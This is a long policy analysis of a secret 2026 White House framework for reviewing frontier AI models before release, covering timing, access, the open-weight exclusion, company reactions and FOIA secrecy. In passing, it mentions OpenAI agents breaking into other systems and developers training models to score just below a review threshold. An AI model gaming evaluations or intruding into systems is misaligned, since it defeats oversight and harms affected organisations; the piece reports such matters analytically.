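It is hard to see how officials would tell a company early in development whether a model is covered, because their tests measure what a model can do, and a half-trained model can do less than the finished one. They could guess from the developer's forecasts or tell the company to come back later. If they usually tell companies to come back later, companies will learn whether a model is covered only when they are nearly ready to launch it. Axios reported the day before the meeting that companies wanted to know early.

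Officials had good reason to ask for nearly finished models. Developers keep training a model and adding safeguards until late in the process, so tests of an early version may not show how the released model will behave. The June dispute over Fable 5, for example, was about a way around its safeguards, and nobody could have tested for that before Anthropic built them. Late submission also helps the companies because they don't have to show the government unfinished work, and it is consistent with the White House's reported promise to leave their A/B tests alone.

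Late submission leaves less time to act on the results. The order's 30 days are a maximum, and no outlet has reported a minimum, so a company could submit a model five days before launch and still follow both the order and the advice from the meeting. AFP wrote that the order called for developers to submit models "30 days before they are publicly released", which makes the maximum look like a requirement.

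### Where would the model be kept, and who could use it?

Only Axios reported the high-security storage and the access logs, but both are plausible. The order requires the government's access to a model to come with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with limits on use and disclosure. Secure storage and access logs are ordinary ways to provide that protection. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could run it without paying the developer and could try to remove its safeguards.

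No report says where the secure environment would be. The order gives the government "access", which could mean a copy of the model on a government computer or a login to the developer's machines. The word "stored" suggests the government would hold a copy, but a developer could store the model in its own secure facility. Whoever holds the model has to protect it and would take much of the blame if someone stole it.

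Axios also reported that during the review period "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not say whose employees. Nolan wrote that this "seems to suggest" limits on the developer's own staff. If that is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment, meaning a company's use of an unreleased model for its own work. Nolan noted that people had called internal deployment a blind spot in earlier proposals for governing AI, and that an unreleased model was involved in the recent hacks by OpenAI's agents.

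That would go well beyond the June 2 order, whose protections apply to the government's access. Nothing in the order limits what a developer does with its own model before release. In the order, "insider risk" most naturally means the risk that someone on the government's side leaks or misuses a company's model. Axios' line may therefore just mean that most government employees would be kept away from the model, which would fit well with the logs.

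The article's wording, however, suggests that "employees" means company staff. Axios calls the reviewers "administration officials" in the same passage, and "employees" in a story about companies usually means the people who work for them. The rule could also apply to both the government and the companies, with each giving access only to people who need it.

The sentence is slightly more likely to refer to government employees, because that reading requires no new power or concession. A company that barred its engineers from a model for a month would struggle to finish it in time for launch, and no outlet has reported a company objecting to such a rule. But this judgement rests on one ambiguous sentence, and a mild limit on company staff, such as a list of approved users, would not be surprising.

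Even under Nolan's reading, the restriction would do little about the blind spot. It would apply only during the review, when the model was nearly ready to launch and staff could already have been using it for months. According to Nolan's newsletter, OpenAI's researchers traced the incident involving its agents to early May, more than two months before the company confirmed it in July.

### Who would do the reviewing?

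Axios reported that "various administration officials" would take part in the review, rather than a single office or agency. This is compatible with the order, which has the NSA's director decide whether a model is covered but treats that decision as separate from the review. The order says only that developers may give access to "the Federal Government", so a larger group could examine a model after the NSA decides it is covered.

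The group could be large, since Section 3 of the order gives a role to six departments and offices. One of them, the Commerce Department, was a late addition, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The draft that leaked in May did not list the Commerce Secretary among the people to consult.

One argument for including all of them is that each may notice a danger the others would miss, since the Treasury knows banks and CISA works with utilities and hospitals. It is also harder for one official to use a group to act on a grudge against a company. But every extra reviewer adds another person who could leak an unreleased model, and no one has reported who would settle a disagreement. If the NSA were satisfied with a model and Commerce were not, the developer would need to know which agency to listen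 to.

The June episodes provided little precedent, since Commerce acted against Anthropic while the cyber and science offices dealt with OpenAI. Nolan reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". Several of the reviewers would presumably come from civilian agencies, but an intelligence agency still decides which models are covered.

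### When do the 30 days begin?

The June 2 order counts the 30 days back from a model's planned release "to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. BGR's analysis and the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* both follow this wording.

Most news reports, including Forlini's and AFP's, instead count back from public release. The wire story *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* specifies release "to the general public". Axios mostly writes "before release", which could mean either.

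For example, suppose a developer plans to give a closed model to trusted partners on March 1, 2027, and to the public on April 12, and the government uses its full 30 days.

| | Counting back from partner release | Counting back from public release |
|---|---|---|
| Government access begins | January 30 | March 13 |
| Partners receive the model | March 1 | March 1 |
| Government access ends | March 1 | April 12 |
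| Public release | April 12 | April 12 |
| Time from government access to public release | 72 days | 30 days |

If the developer counts back from partner release, officials see the model before any other outsider. They can use what they learn to help choose the partners and can warn the developer before the partners get the model. But the developer needs a nearly finished model by the end of January, ten weeks before the public gets it.

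If it counts back from public release, the partners will have had the model for 12 days before the government gets access. A partner could have leaked or misused the model by then, and officials would have had to help choose the partners before testing it under the framework. The developer gets a shorter process and can submit a version closer to the one it will sell.

The order's wording is clear, so the news reports are probably using shorthand. But the advice to submit models "as close to public release as possible" doesn't fit that wording well. In the example, even a developer that handed over its model on the last day of February would be six weeks from public release. Officials may have been describing how finished the model should be rather than a date, or they may expect partner stages to be short. The framework may also count from public release despite the order's wording, and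 nobody who has seen it has said so.

The gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was much shorter, at 13 days between the partner preview and the general release. But Sam Altman wrote, in a post that the Center for American Progress quotes, that the limited preview had replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The order counts from the date when developers "plan" to release a model to partners, and a developer in OpenAI's position would have had no such date until the government asked for one. Under the framework, a company could begin its review expecting to launch in 30 days and learn halfway through that officials wanted a partner release first.

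### What happens after the review?

No outlet has reported what officials told the companies about a bad result, or what would count as one. A high score on the hacking tests can't be a failure in itself, because a model is covered only if it scores high. The same skill also makes the model useful to the defenders who would get it early. The review may therefore have no pass mark, and may mainly affect how long the partner stage lasts and who takes part.

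No one has reported whether a company could release a model over officials' objections. Under the June 2 order it could, since the framework is voluntary and Section 3 creates no licensing requirement. Forlini noted that this raises the question of how the administration would enforce anything. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration can already enforce its requests because, after the export controls on Anthropic's models, every developer knows what could happen if it refuses one. That is a reasonable interpretation of what happened in June. The think tank also claims that the president is "determining the standards those models must meet", which is harder to support because nobody outside the process has seen any standards.

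Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit. The framework might offer stronger protection, for example through a signed nondisclosure agreement, but no report mentions one.

The trusted partners' identities are also still secret. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unsettled in October whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. The Center for American Progress article, also by Conner, describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. There is no sign that anything like this has happened. The order says early access is meant to promote "secure innovation"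 and protect critical infrastructure, but it doesn't limit who can be a partner.

According to Bot Mutiny, the government's reason for withholding the 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners is that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists sent to the cyber office. So it appears that a developer submits a list of customers and officials decide which of them may have the model. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) claims that the executive branch is choosing both which companies can release products and which customers get access. The records support the claim about customers but don't establish the one about companies.

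The earliest message is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework and one day before OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6. Bot Mutiny's summary doesn't identify the lab that received it. If it was OpenAI, Axios correctly reported that the government had approved the participants, and OpenAI understated the government's role when it said it had "shared" their participation.

Choosing partners from AI companies' lists of important customers would probably leave out most rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order names these among the organisations that should get help with cyber defence, including access to covered models where appropriate.

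## Did officials rule out testing open-weight models?

Officials told the companies that the framework did not cover open-weight models, but they apparently did not promise to keep it that way. Reuters reported that such models would not go through the voluntary tests, and Bloomberg reported that this included models from Chinese developers. The Daily Signal reported that officials were thinking about changing the framework's text on open models.

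### Can all four accounts be true?

Axios gives the most specific account. Its sources said the definition of a covered model excludes open models. The text also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

Sources for two other newspapers agree about the exclusion. Dahlkamp and colleagues cited three people familiar with the policy. The Wall Street Journal story *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cited "people familiar with the matter", who said that the review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills.

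The Standard, citing Bloomberg, reports that the White House told American companies that their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would not be subject to testing, but it doesn't identify Bloomberg's sources. The claim is consistent with Ramkumar's, since a rule that covers only closed American models would exclude open Chinese ones. It is less clear whether closed Chinese models would be tested, because the definition Axios reported doesn't mention nationality.

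Mitchell wrote the Daily Signal's story as an addition to the other reports, though it appears to differ from them. Citing sources familiar with the meeting, Mitchell reported that open models were "currently exempted" and that officials had told the companies they were considering an expansion. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency story that draws on American press reports, gives this some support. It says that open-weight models might have to go through review later if their capabilities jump, but it doesn't say that officials told the companies so.

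All four accounts can be true, because the text left out open models, wherever they came from, and officials said that this might change. To include open models later, officials would have to rewrite the definition of a covered model. They could keep the sentence about not restricting open models after release, because the tests take place before release.

It is harder to know how serious officials were, because "under consideration" could describe an amendment someone had already drafted, or a polite answer to a question from Nvidia.

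The exclusion doesn't come from the June 2 order. Section 3 refers to "AI models" without separating open from closed, and its disclaimer of any licensing requirement lists the "publication" and "distribution" of models, words that describe an open-weight release at least as well as a closed one. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai also noted that the order had not made the distinction explicit. No outlet has reported who added the exclusion or whether it was in the July draft. Since the order doesn't require it, officials could presumably remove it without a new order from Trump.

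### Why leave open models out?

The White House had not explained the exclusion when Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* came out the day after the meeting. The newsletter suggested two possible reasons, one being that anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, which would make a safety review "pretty toothless". Fudan University's analysis makes the related argument that the government can test a model from a company like OpenAI early because the company controls the model's weights, interfaces and release timing.

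But an open-weight developer also controls all of those things until it publishes the weights. Nvidia could hand an unreleased model to the government as easily as OpenAI could. If nobody can recall a model after its release, that is a reason to test it beforehand.

The argument about safeguards is stronger, but it applies only to part of a review. Checking whether an open model refuses to help hackers is of little use if anyone can remove the refusals. But the tests in the June 2 order measure cyber skill, which remains after the safeguards are removed. If an open model scored high, its developer could still give it to banks and hospitals a few weeks before everyone else, so that they could look for their own security flaws.

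That partner stage would be riskier for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Partners can use a closed model through its developer's service without holding a copy. An open-weight developer could set up the same kind of service for a few weeks, but if it sent partners the weights, a single leak would amount to a full release.

According to Tech Brew, the more likely reason for the exclusion was that the administration wants American companies to build more open models and compete with cheap Chinese ones. In an interview quoted by Tech Brew, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source". In Las Vegas that week, he said such models had a "tremendous role", according to The Standard. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to become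 a top choice around the world.

Industry was asking for much the same thing. A letter on open-weight models, published by Microsoft (2026), urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". A review before release could burden open-model developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the maker of the Firefox browser, puts the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones on average. A 30-day review would add another month to that gap, while Chinese developers could publish whenever they liked.

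On paper, though, the review would burden very few open developers, because it is voluntary and meant for models with state-of-the-art skills. Ramkumar's sources thought even Meta might not have to submit its models. A startup with a modest open model would have had little reason to worry about the text, even without an exclusion.

An open-weight developer might reasonably fear that a "voluntary" review would become less voluntary in practice. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. OpenAI can afford lawyers and regular trips to Washington to manage that risk. Many open-weight developers can't, so a formal exclusion is more valuable to them than a promise that the review is optional.

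### Do the Chinese models escape?

Critics most often object that the exclusion exempts the models that worry Washington most. Nolan named the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which keep landing "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, similarly said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones. Chan thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few companies controlling closed AI than of Chinese competition.

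Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, replied that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", Moonshot's and Alibaba's models. Another source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that".

This reply seems right. No voluntary framework would have gotten Moonshot to send its next model to the NSA before release, even one that covered every open model in the world. Once the weights are public, American officials can run whatever secret tests they like without Moonshot's permission.

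Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told Axios that leaving open models out of testing could help Chinese open-source companies, which he doubted the administration wanted. The article doesn't explain how, but one possibility is that American closed models would wait for a review while Chinese open models went straight to customers.

If so, ending the exclusion would make the problem worse, because American open models, the closest substitutes for Chinese ones, would also have to wait. Such a delay is a better reason to keep reviews short, or to have none, than to review more American models.

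The government has other ways to act against Chinese models, by restricting or discouraging their use by American companies. According to Axios, the administration considered an order last year that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered adding developers to the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The NSA and Cairncross's office considered an official warning against using Chinese models. Hoefer described these questions of access and government purchasing as a separate, ongoing fight.

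Officials could also act against distillation, training a model on another model's outputs. They had become more vocal about Chinese companies doing this to American models. But the letter Microsoft published defends distillation as a "widely used technique" and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. A broad crackdown could therefore hurt some of the American open-weight developers the administration is trying to encourage.

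### Why would an open developer want a review?

Some open-weight developers were unhappy to be left out. Nolan reported that smaller and open-source labs worried customers would drift towards closed models that looked "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy also favours big companies, because they are the ones that have read the rules.

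The worry is most plausible for customers in cautious industries. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) explains that banks and retailers like open models because they can run them privately and control the cost and where their data goes. But a bank also has to justify its choice of supplier to its risk managers. It can easily tell them that the government looked at a model before release, even if outsiders don't know what the government looked for.

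The review may have no pass mark, so there may be nothing to approve, though a salesperson might still mention it. The lost sales are a prediction so far, and Nolan doesn't describe a customer who has switched. Nolan also reports the opposite view, that the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. The exclusion could hurt an open developer that sells to hospitals and help one that sells to startups.

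Officials could fix this by letting open developers volunteer their models, but according to Nolan, companies that work with open weights don't know whether they can submit a model or what it would mean if they did. Companies could ask officials whether a model counts as covered, but under the definition Axios reported, no open model would count, however dangerous it was.

Open-weight developers could presumably still ask to join the Commerce Department's testing programme at CAISI, which predates the framework. Joining would give them something to show customers, but not necessarily the framework's help with choosing trusted partners.

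The reports also don't explain how officials would treat a model that a company first sells as a closed service and later releases with open weights. If it counts as closed at launch, it could go through the review like any other closed model. If the plan to publish the weights makes it open from the start, a company could avoid the review by announcing such a plan and then delaying the release.

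### Did the White House change the exclusion later?

On August 13, PYMNTS, citing a story in the magazine WIRED, reported that the White House was preparing to change the framework so that it could cover open models once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". Mitchell had said the White House was considering this step. PYMNTS wrote that it would reverse, or at least soften, what officials had told the companies earlier in the month.

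No report appears to confirm that the White House had made the change by early December. The copy of the framework on the government's October list of withheld records is dated July 31, which is weak evidence that officials had not replaced it. The list could omit a newer version, because agencies often search only for records created before a cutoff date. Because the framework is secret, officials could also have changed the rule and told only the affected companies.

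How much the change would matter depends on what "frontier-level" means. Open models were close behind closed ones in September. Mozilla's report cites an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which the top four models were closed and the next four were open, with the best open model three points behind the leader. Mozilla also estimates that the length of the tasks open models can handle is doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models, so the gap may be shrinking.

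If the government set a fixed threshold at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, an open model four months behind would have reached it in early August, around the time of the meeting. This estimate is rough because the four-month lag is an average across general abilities, and open models could be further behind at hacking.

If "frontier-level" is instead a standard that rises as the best models improve, as "state-of-the-art" may be, an open model that stays four months behind them will never qualify. The White House could then add open models to the framework without ever reviewing one.

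## How did the administration and the companies describe the meeting afterward?

Neither side has given an on-the-record account of the meeting. The administration's statements all came from unnamed officials before the meeting. OpenAI published a post about the framework around the same time, but wrote it before the administration had acted. Everything known about the discussion comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

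### What the administration said

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that "discussions with industry about next steps are underway." An official told CBS News the same but gave no details of what the framework contained. The White House wouldn't tell Axios who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

The official didn't say in the statement to Axios whether any company had accepted the text, and "next steps" could mean anything from a signing ceremony to a first test. The official also had a reason to stress completion, because the alternative was to admit that the agencies had missed a deadline Trump had set.

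On Tuesday morning, the White House would not tell Semafor whether it planned to publish the framework. After the meeting, it declined to comment to Axios, and it did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the text private and what event it was planning.

This silence is weak evidence that officials had no strong objection to the anonymous accounts. A month earlier, when a source said the administration had given GPT-5.6 a green light, a White House official disputed the claim and Axios added the denial to its story. No similar denial followed the reports about August 4. But officials may have decided that correcting one detail of a private document would lead to questions about the rest.

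Some later coverage suggests that the White House said more. On August 12, Campus Technology wrote that the White House had "announced it is moving forward" with the framework. But the only White House official the article quotes is the one who spoke to Axios before the meeting. The article also reports that the White House announced no agreements afterward.

No official appears to have given a fuller account since then. The closest thing to one is the government's October list of withheld records, which doesn't show what anyone said in the meeting.

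### What the companies said

Before the meeting, Meta confirmed that it had been invited, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google declined to comment. None of the main news stories published afterward quotes a company on what happened there. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have made no known public statement about it. Their silence doesn't show whether they liked what they heard, since after the government's interventions in June a company had little to gain from discussing a private White House briefing in the press.

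SiliconANGLE's story on the meeting quoted Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, as saying that the administration's "expected action this week" could be "an important step" towards a credible national framework. This can appear to be OpenAI's reaction that evening, but Lehane was referring to action that was still expected.

But Lehane's words come from *Keeping America out in front on AI*, a post in OpenAI's newsletter, The Prompt, and were not a reaction to the meeting. The post refers to Sam Altman's recent talks with federal policymakers, probably during his visit of July 29 and 30, and SiliconANGLE was quoting it by the evening of August 4. So "this week" could mean either the week of the August 1 deadline or the week of the meeting. Either way, OpenAI was describing what it hoped the administration would do.

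In the post, OpenAI asked for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that would let companies release models quickly. In its talks with the administration and Congress, OpenAI had pushed for CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to play a central role in deciding which models need review, by what criteria and how fast. The June 2 order had already put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which models are covered.

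OpenAI nevertheless described the administration as working toward "a more defined CAISI process". OpenAI had read the July draft, so its wording may be a hint that CAISI has a larger role in the framework than the order suggests. That would fit Axios' report that officials from several parts of the administration would review each model. But companies also write posts like this to influence policy, and OpenAI may have been describing the process it wanted as if the administration had already chosen it.

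If sources described the framework correctly after the meeting, OpenAI got a time limit but not the defined criteria it wanted.

OpenAI reported two more security breaches hours after the meeting ended, according to Semafor. On September 9, Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI wanted the rules to apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable models and urged Congress to pass a law before it adjourned.

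This could mean that OpenAI thought the voluntary framework wasn't enough, or it could have been happy with the framework and still wanted a federal law to avoid having to follow different rules in different states. The newsletter post had already asked Congress for national standards, partly for that reason.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to criticising the White House's framework. In a mid-August essay on AI, he argued that "delaying releases by even a month may cede America's lead". Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, interpreted this as gentle criticism of the framework. That reading seems likely, since the framework allows up to 30 days for review and Meta's staff had attended the briefing less than two weeks earlier.

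Zuckerberg also proposed that companies share "intermediate training checkpoints" with the government instead of waiting until training is complete. But officials had reportedly told companies on August 4 to submit models as close to release as possible. Zuckerberg's approach would give officials more time without delaying a launch, but they would be testing an unfinished model. His essay doesn't show whether anyone from Meta made this argument at the meeting.

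### Was the text final or still a draft?

Fortune published two descriptions of the framework on the same evening. At 5:24 p.m., Gioino wrote that companies were discussing a "finished" framework. At 6:53 p.m., Forlini wrote that the companies had come to review "the current draft of the proposal" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. Forlini attributed the list of attendees to people familiar with the matter but gave no source for the word "draft".

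Most other reports describe the text as finished. The Information, citing five people, called it "the completed version" before the meeting, and Axios called it "recently completed" afterward. The Information's sources suggest that the claim didn't rest only on the White House official, who had a deadline to defend. But the day before the meeting, four people told Politico that they expected companies to review a draft.

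The best evidence is that the copy of the framework on the government's October list is dated July 31. If officials had shown companies a draft on August 4 and then revised it, the list should include a later version, unless the list left out newer records.

The agencies had probably finished writing the text, but officials reportedly said at the meeting that they might extend it to open models. Transformer's summary of WIRED's August story about that change gives the threshold as "Mythos-level cyber capabilities", which suggests that it is fixed.

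The testing arrangements were also unfinished. Campus Technology reported on August 12 that the White House was still deciding what roles CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (the Commerce agency that houses CAISI) would play in evaluating models. The White House science office was still working on testing standards. A staff member who heard at the meeting that these matters were undecided could reasonably have called the framework a draft, even if nobody planned to edit its seven pages.

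The distinction between a draft and a final text matters less than usual for a voluntary framework. Companies can normally bargain over a draft but have to take or leave a final text. Here, if enough developers had refused to take part, officials would have had to change the framework even if they had called it final.

### Did the companies agree to take part?

On August 6, Nolan wrote in Fortune that the companies at the meeting had "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but gave no source. The other main reports on the meeting don't mention an agreement. Campus Technology wrote six days later that no participant had publicly described a final agreement.

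Forlini wrote that the companies that would know the details "may choose to participate", which also suggests that they had not yet committed. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms that had not been briefed might not opt in. That worry was about companies outside the room, but it implies that joining was a separate step from hearing about the framework.

Nolan's sentence also can't mean that every company at the meeting promised to submit its models. Nvidia, which attended, is known for open-weight models, which the framework reportedly excluded. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that even Meta might not have to submit anything. And the companies sent staff, who would usually need their bosses' approval before promising to hand over an unreleased model.

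The companies may have agreed to something weaker, such as supporting the general approach or not objecting to the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had helped edit the text in July, so they could easily have endorsed it. Those three companies and Microsoft had already joined CAISI's voluntary testing programme, and they may have seen the framework as a continuation of it.

An article reposted by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, refers to the six large companies as "taking part in the process". This could mean that they had joined the review programme, or only that they were taking part in the talks. The article uses the phrase to explain who would know the framework's details.

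The evidence for OpenAI is better than for the others, but it dates from June. In the week Trump signed the order, George Osborne, the company's head of countries, told CNBC that OpenAI would sign up to the framework, according to *OpenAI Agrees To Let The Government Test Its AI Before Release*. Later that month, OpenAI wrote in a blog post, quoted by *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, that it was working with the administration to develop the framework. Osborne spoke about two months before the text was finished, so his promise shows willingness rather than agreement to particular terms.

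After the September roundtable with Trump, six companies signed a set of safety commitments, which the White House publicised. If they had made a similar commitment on August 4, the administration would have had an obvious reason to announce it, even while keeping the framework private. Nolan's claim is probably true in the loose sense that nobody walked out, but there is no good evidence that the companies made a formal commitment that day.

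### Did the promised public event take place?

Officials told companies at the meeting that they would host a public event "touting the framework" later in August, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Forlini gave a vaguer account, in which "attendees floated the idea" of a future event, perhaps to continue the discussion.

Semafor's version seems more accurate. The invitation had already mentioned a related event, so the idea probably came from the White House. Officials also wouldn't need a public event to continue a private discussion.

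No report has surfaced of an official public event in August to promote the framework. On September 9, Gold wrote that the White House had "previewed" the framework to selected companies in August, but didn't mention a public event. Reporters had spent weeks trying to learn about the framework and were unlikely to ignore such an event, so it probably didn't happen that month.

The White House may have postponed the event, or the September roundtable may have replaced it. But no known report connects the two, and the companies at the roundtable signed safety commitments rather than the framework.

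The administration also had practical reasons to drop the event. It would have had to promote a document it refused to show anyone, while planning to change one of the document's main exclusions. Reporters would have asked about the growing number of cases in which AI models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Has any model gone through the framework?

Two launches in mid-August were early candidates for government review. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a cybersecurity model, to the most exclusive tier of its security programme. A full 30-day review before that launch would have had to start in mid-July, before the framework was finished. Elon Musk's AI company, which Transformer calls SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 and claimed it tied with GPT-5.6 on a general index of AI ability. Transformer's notes on the two launches don't mention a government review of either model.

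OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, is a much better test. Altman went to Washington to brief officials on it the week before the meeting. By mid-August, according to Transformer, OpenAI had delayed its release because it might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under the company's safety policy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that rating when the company released Astra on September 3. It said that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

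If the framework covers any model, it should cover this one, though that doesn't establish that OpenAI submitted it.

OpenAI had a reason to cooperate with officials in August. That month, Transformer noted reports that the company's relationship with the White House was under threat because it had hired Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser. One official complained that Ball's supposed insider knowledge was "actively undermining OpenAI".

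The dates are compatible with a review under the framework, since a full 30-day window ending on September 3 would have opened on August 4, the day of the meeting. This may well be a coincidence. Nobody has reported when officials got access to Astra or how long they kept it.

OpenAI also paused some internal use of Astra in August and tightened its security. The pause resembles the limit on "employees" that Axios' sources described, which might apply to a developer's own staff. But OpenAI presented these steps as its own decisions, and Ball, who was working there by then, praised the company for accepting slower development. These steps show that a developer can restrict its staff's access to a model shortly before launch, but not that the government asked OpenAI to do so.

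OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers due to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to keep the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

The partner stage for the general version looks much shorter than many developers might have feared. GPT-5.6 had spent 13 days in limited preview. Altman had written in August that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy, so OpenAI presumably pushed for a quick release. But the restricted stage for the strongest cyber features had no announced end.

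It is unclear whether officials helped choose Astra's first users, though the withheld messages to AI labs suggest they have done so for at least some models.

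## Was there good reason to keep the framework from the public?

There was good reason to keep parts of the framework secret, but the administration has never given a convincing reason to withhold all seven pages. It gave no reason on August 4. Officials told the companies that the White House would not release the document publicly, people familiar with the meeting told Semafor. Axios, which broke the story with three sources, reported that only companies in the process would get the details.

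A White House official had hinted the day before that the framework might not be made public. The June 2 order does not classify the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the text. The official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Nothing in the order requires the White House to publish the framework, so officials could legally keep it private, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to.

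The remark also implies that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit to obtain the text, treats the remark as an acknowledgement that it was. The point became important in October, when the government finally gave legal grounds for keeping the framework secret.

### What harm could publishing it do?

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* gives the best case for secrecy and notes that the administration had not made it in public. A published framework would show sophisticated adversaries what the government checks and what it doesn't. Governments often withhold security criteria for that reason.

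Some of the text may well be sensitive. If the framework names the secure facility where a model would be kept or describes how officials log in, publishing it would help anyone who wanted to steal an unreleased model. It might also describe the classified tests closely enough for a reader to guess the threshold. These are guesses, because no leaked account includes such details.

The Next Web replies that officials could publish an outline of the review without publishing the tests themselves. An attacker learns little from knowing who conducts a review and how long it takes. This seems right, and officials could black out any lines that would help an attacker. Officials also briefed the leading developers, so secrecy does little to stop developers from gaming the review, for example by training a model to score just below the threshold.

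Protecting company secrets seems a weak reason to withhold the framework, because rules written for every developer shouldn't contain any one developer's secrets. The government doesn't seem to think the framework contains any either. On October 30, when it refused to hand over its records, it cited the confidential business information exemption for its messages to AI labs but not for the framework, according to Bot Mutiny.

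For the framework, the government cited three other exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act:

- Exemption 1 covers classified national security information. The letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.
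- Exemption 5 covers presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

Exemption 1 covers only properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or parts of it may have been classified all along. If the whole text was already classified on August 4, the companies' staff would have needed security clearances to read it, and no report of the meeting mentions clearances.

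The other two exemptions are also hard to apply here. The 2015 law shields companies that share information about cyber threats, so it might cover what a developer submits, but it less clearly covers the government's own procedure. Exemption 5 mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, but the White House had already called the framework complete and briefed outsiders on it. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

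The government also said it could not separate out and release any part of the records. This is its least convincing claim, because Axios published the definition of a covered model on the day of the meeting, and it is hard to see how that helped an attacker.

Officials may also have had reasons that had little to do with security. They were already considering extending the framework to open models, and a secret rule is easier to change than a public one. A published rulebook would have looked a lot like the "oversight" that the White House had denied conducting in June. These motives are inferred, but they would explain why officials withheld the whole document instead of a few lines, though they wouldn't justify that decision.

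### Can a company volunteer for rules it hasn't read?

Semafor reported that people in the industry worried that firms without a briefing might not opt in. That worry is understandable, because a startup would have to decide whether to give the government its most valuable product without knowing who would hold it, who would pay if it leaked or whether the company could withdraw.

A startup could ask to see the rules, and Axios' report suggests that a company that joined the process would get to see them. Few companies outside the meeting were likely to qualify, so keeping the framework from the public probably did little practical harm in August.

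But before it could read the terms, a company would still have to approach officials and perhaps reveal that it had an unusually capable model. This also hurts the government, because a voluntary review only works if developers join. Publishing the terms of participation would have solved this problem without revealing any of the tests.

### Can anyone outside check the review?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reported. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the AI Now Institute, said the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" or see who helped shape the framework.

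Ibrahim's complaint about benchmarks is really about the June 2 order, which made the tests classified. Publishing the framework would not reveal the tests, but it would let outsiders check simpler things, such as which agencies take part, how long they keep a model and what a developer can do if it disagrees.

The Cato Institute's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026) objects that an evaluation is supposed to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If nobody knows who the evaluators are, what they assume or what they found, the public has to take the word of the White House and the companies.

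A supporter of the framework could reply that its purpose under the order is to get models that are good at hacking to defenders early, not to reassure the public. Officials could manage that early access well without telling anyone how, just as a bank can fix its security flaws without publishing a list of them.

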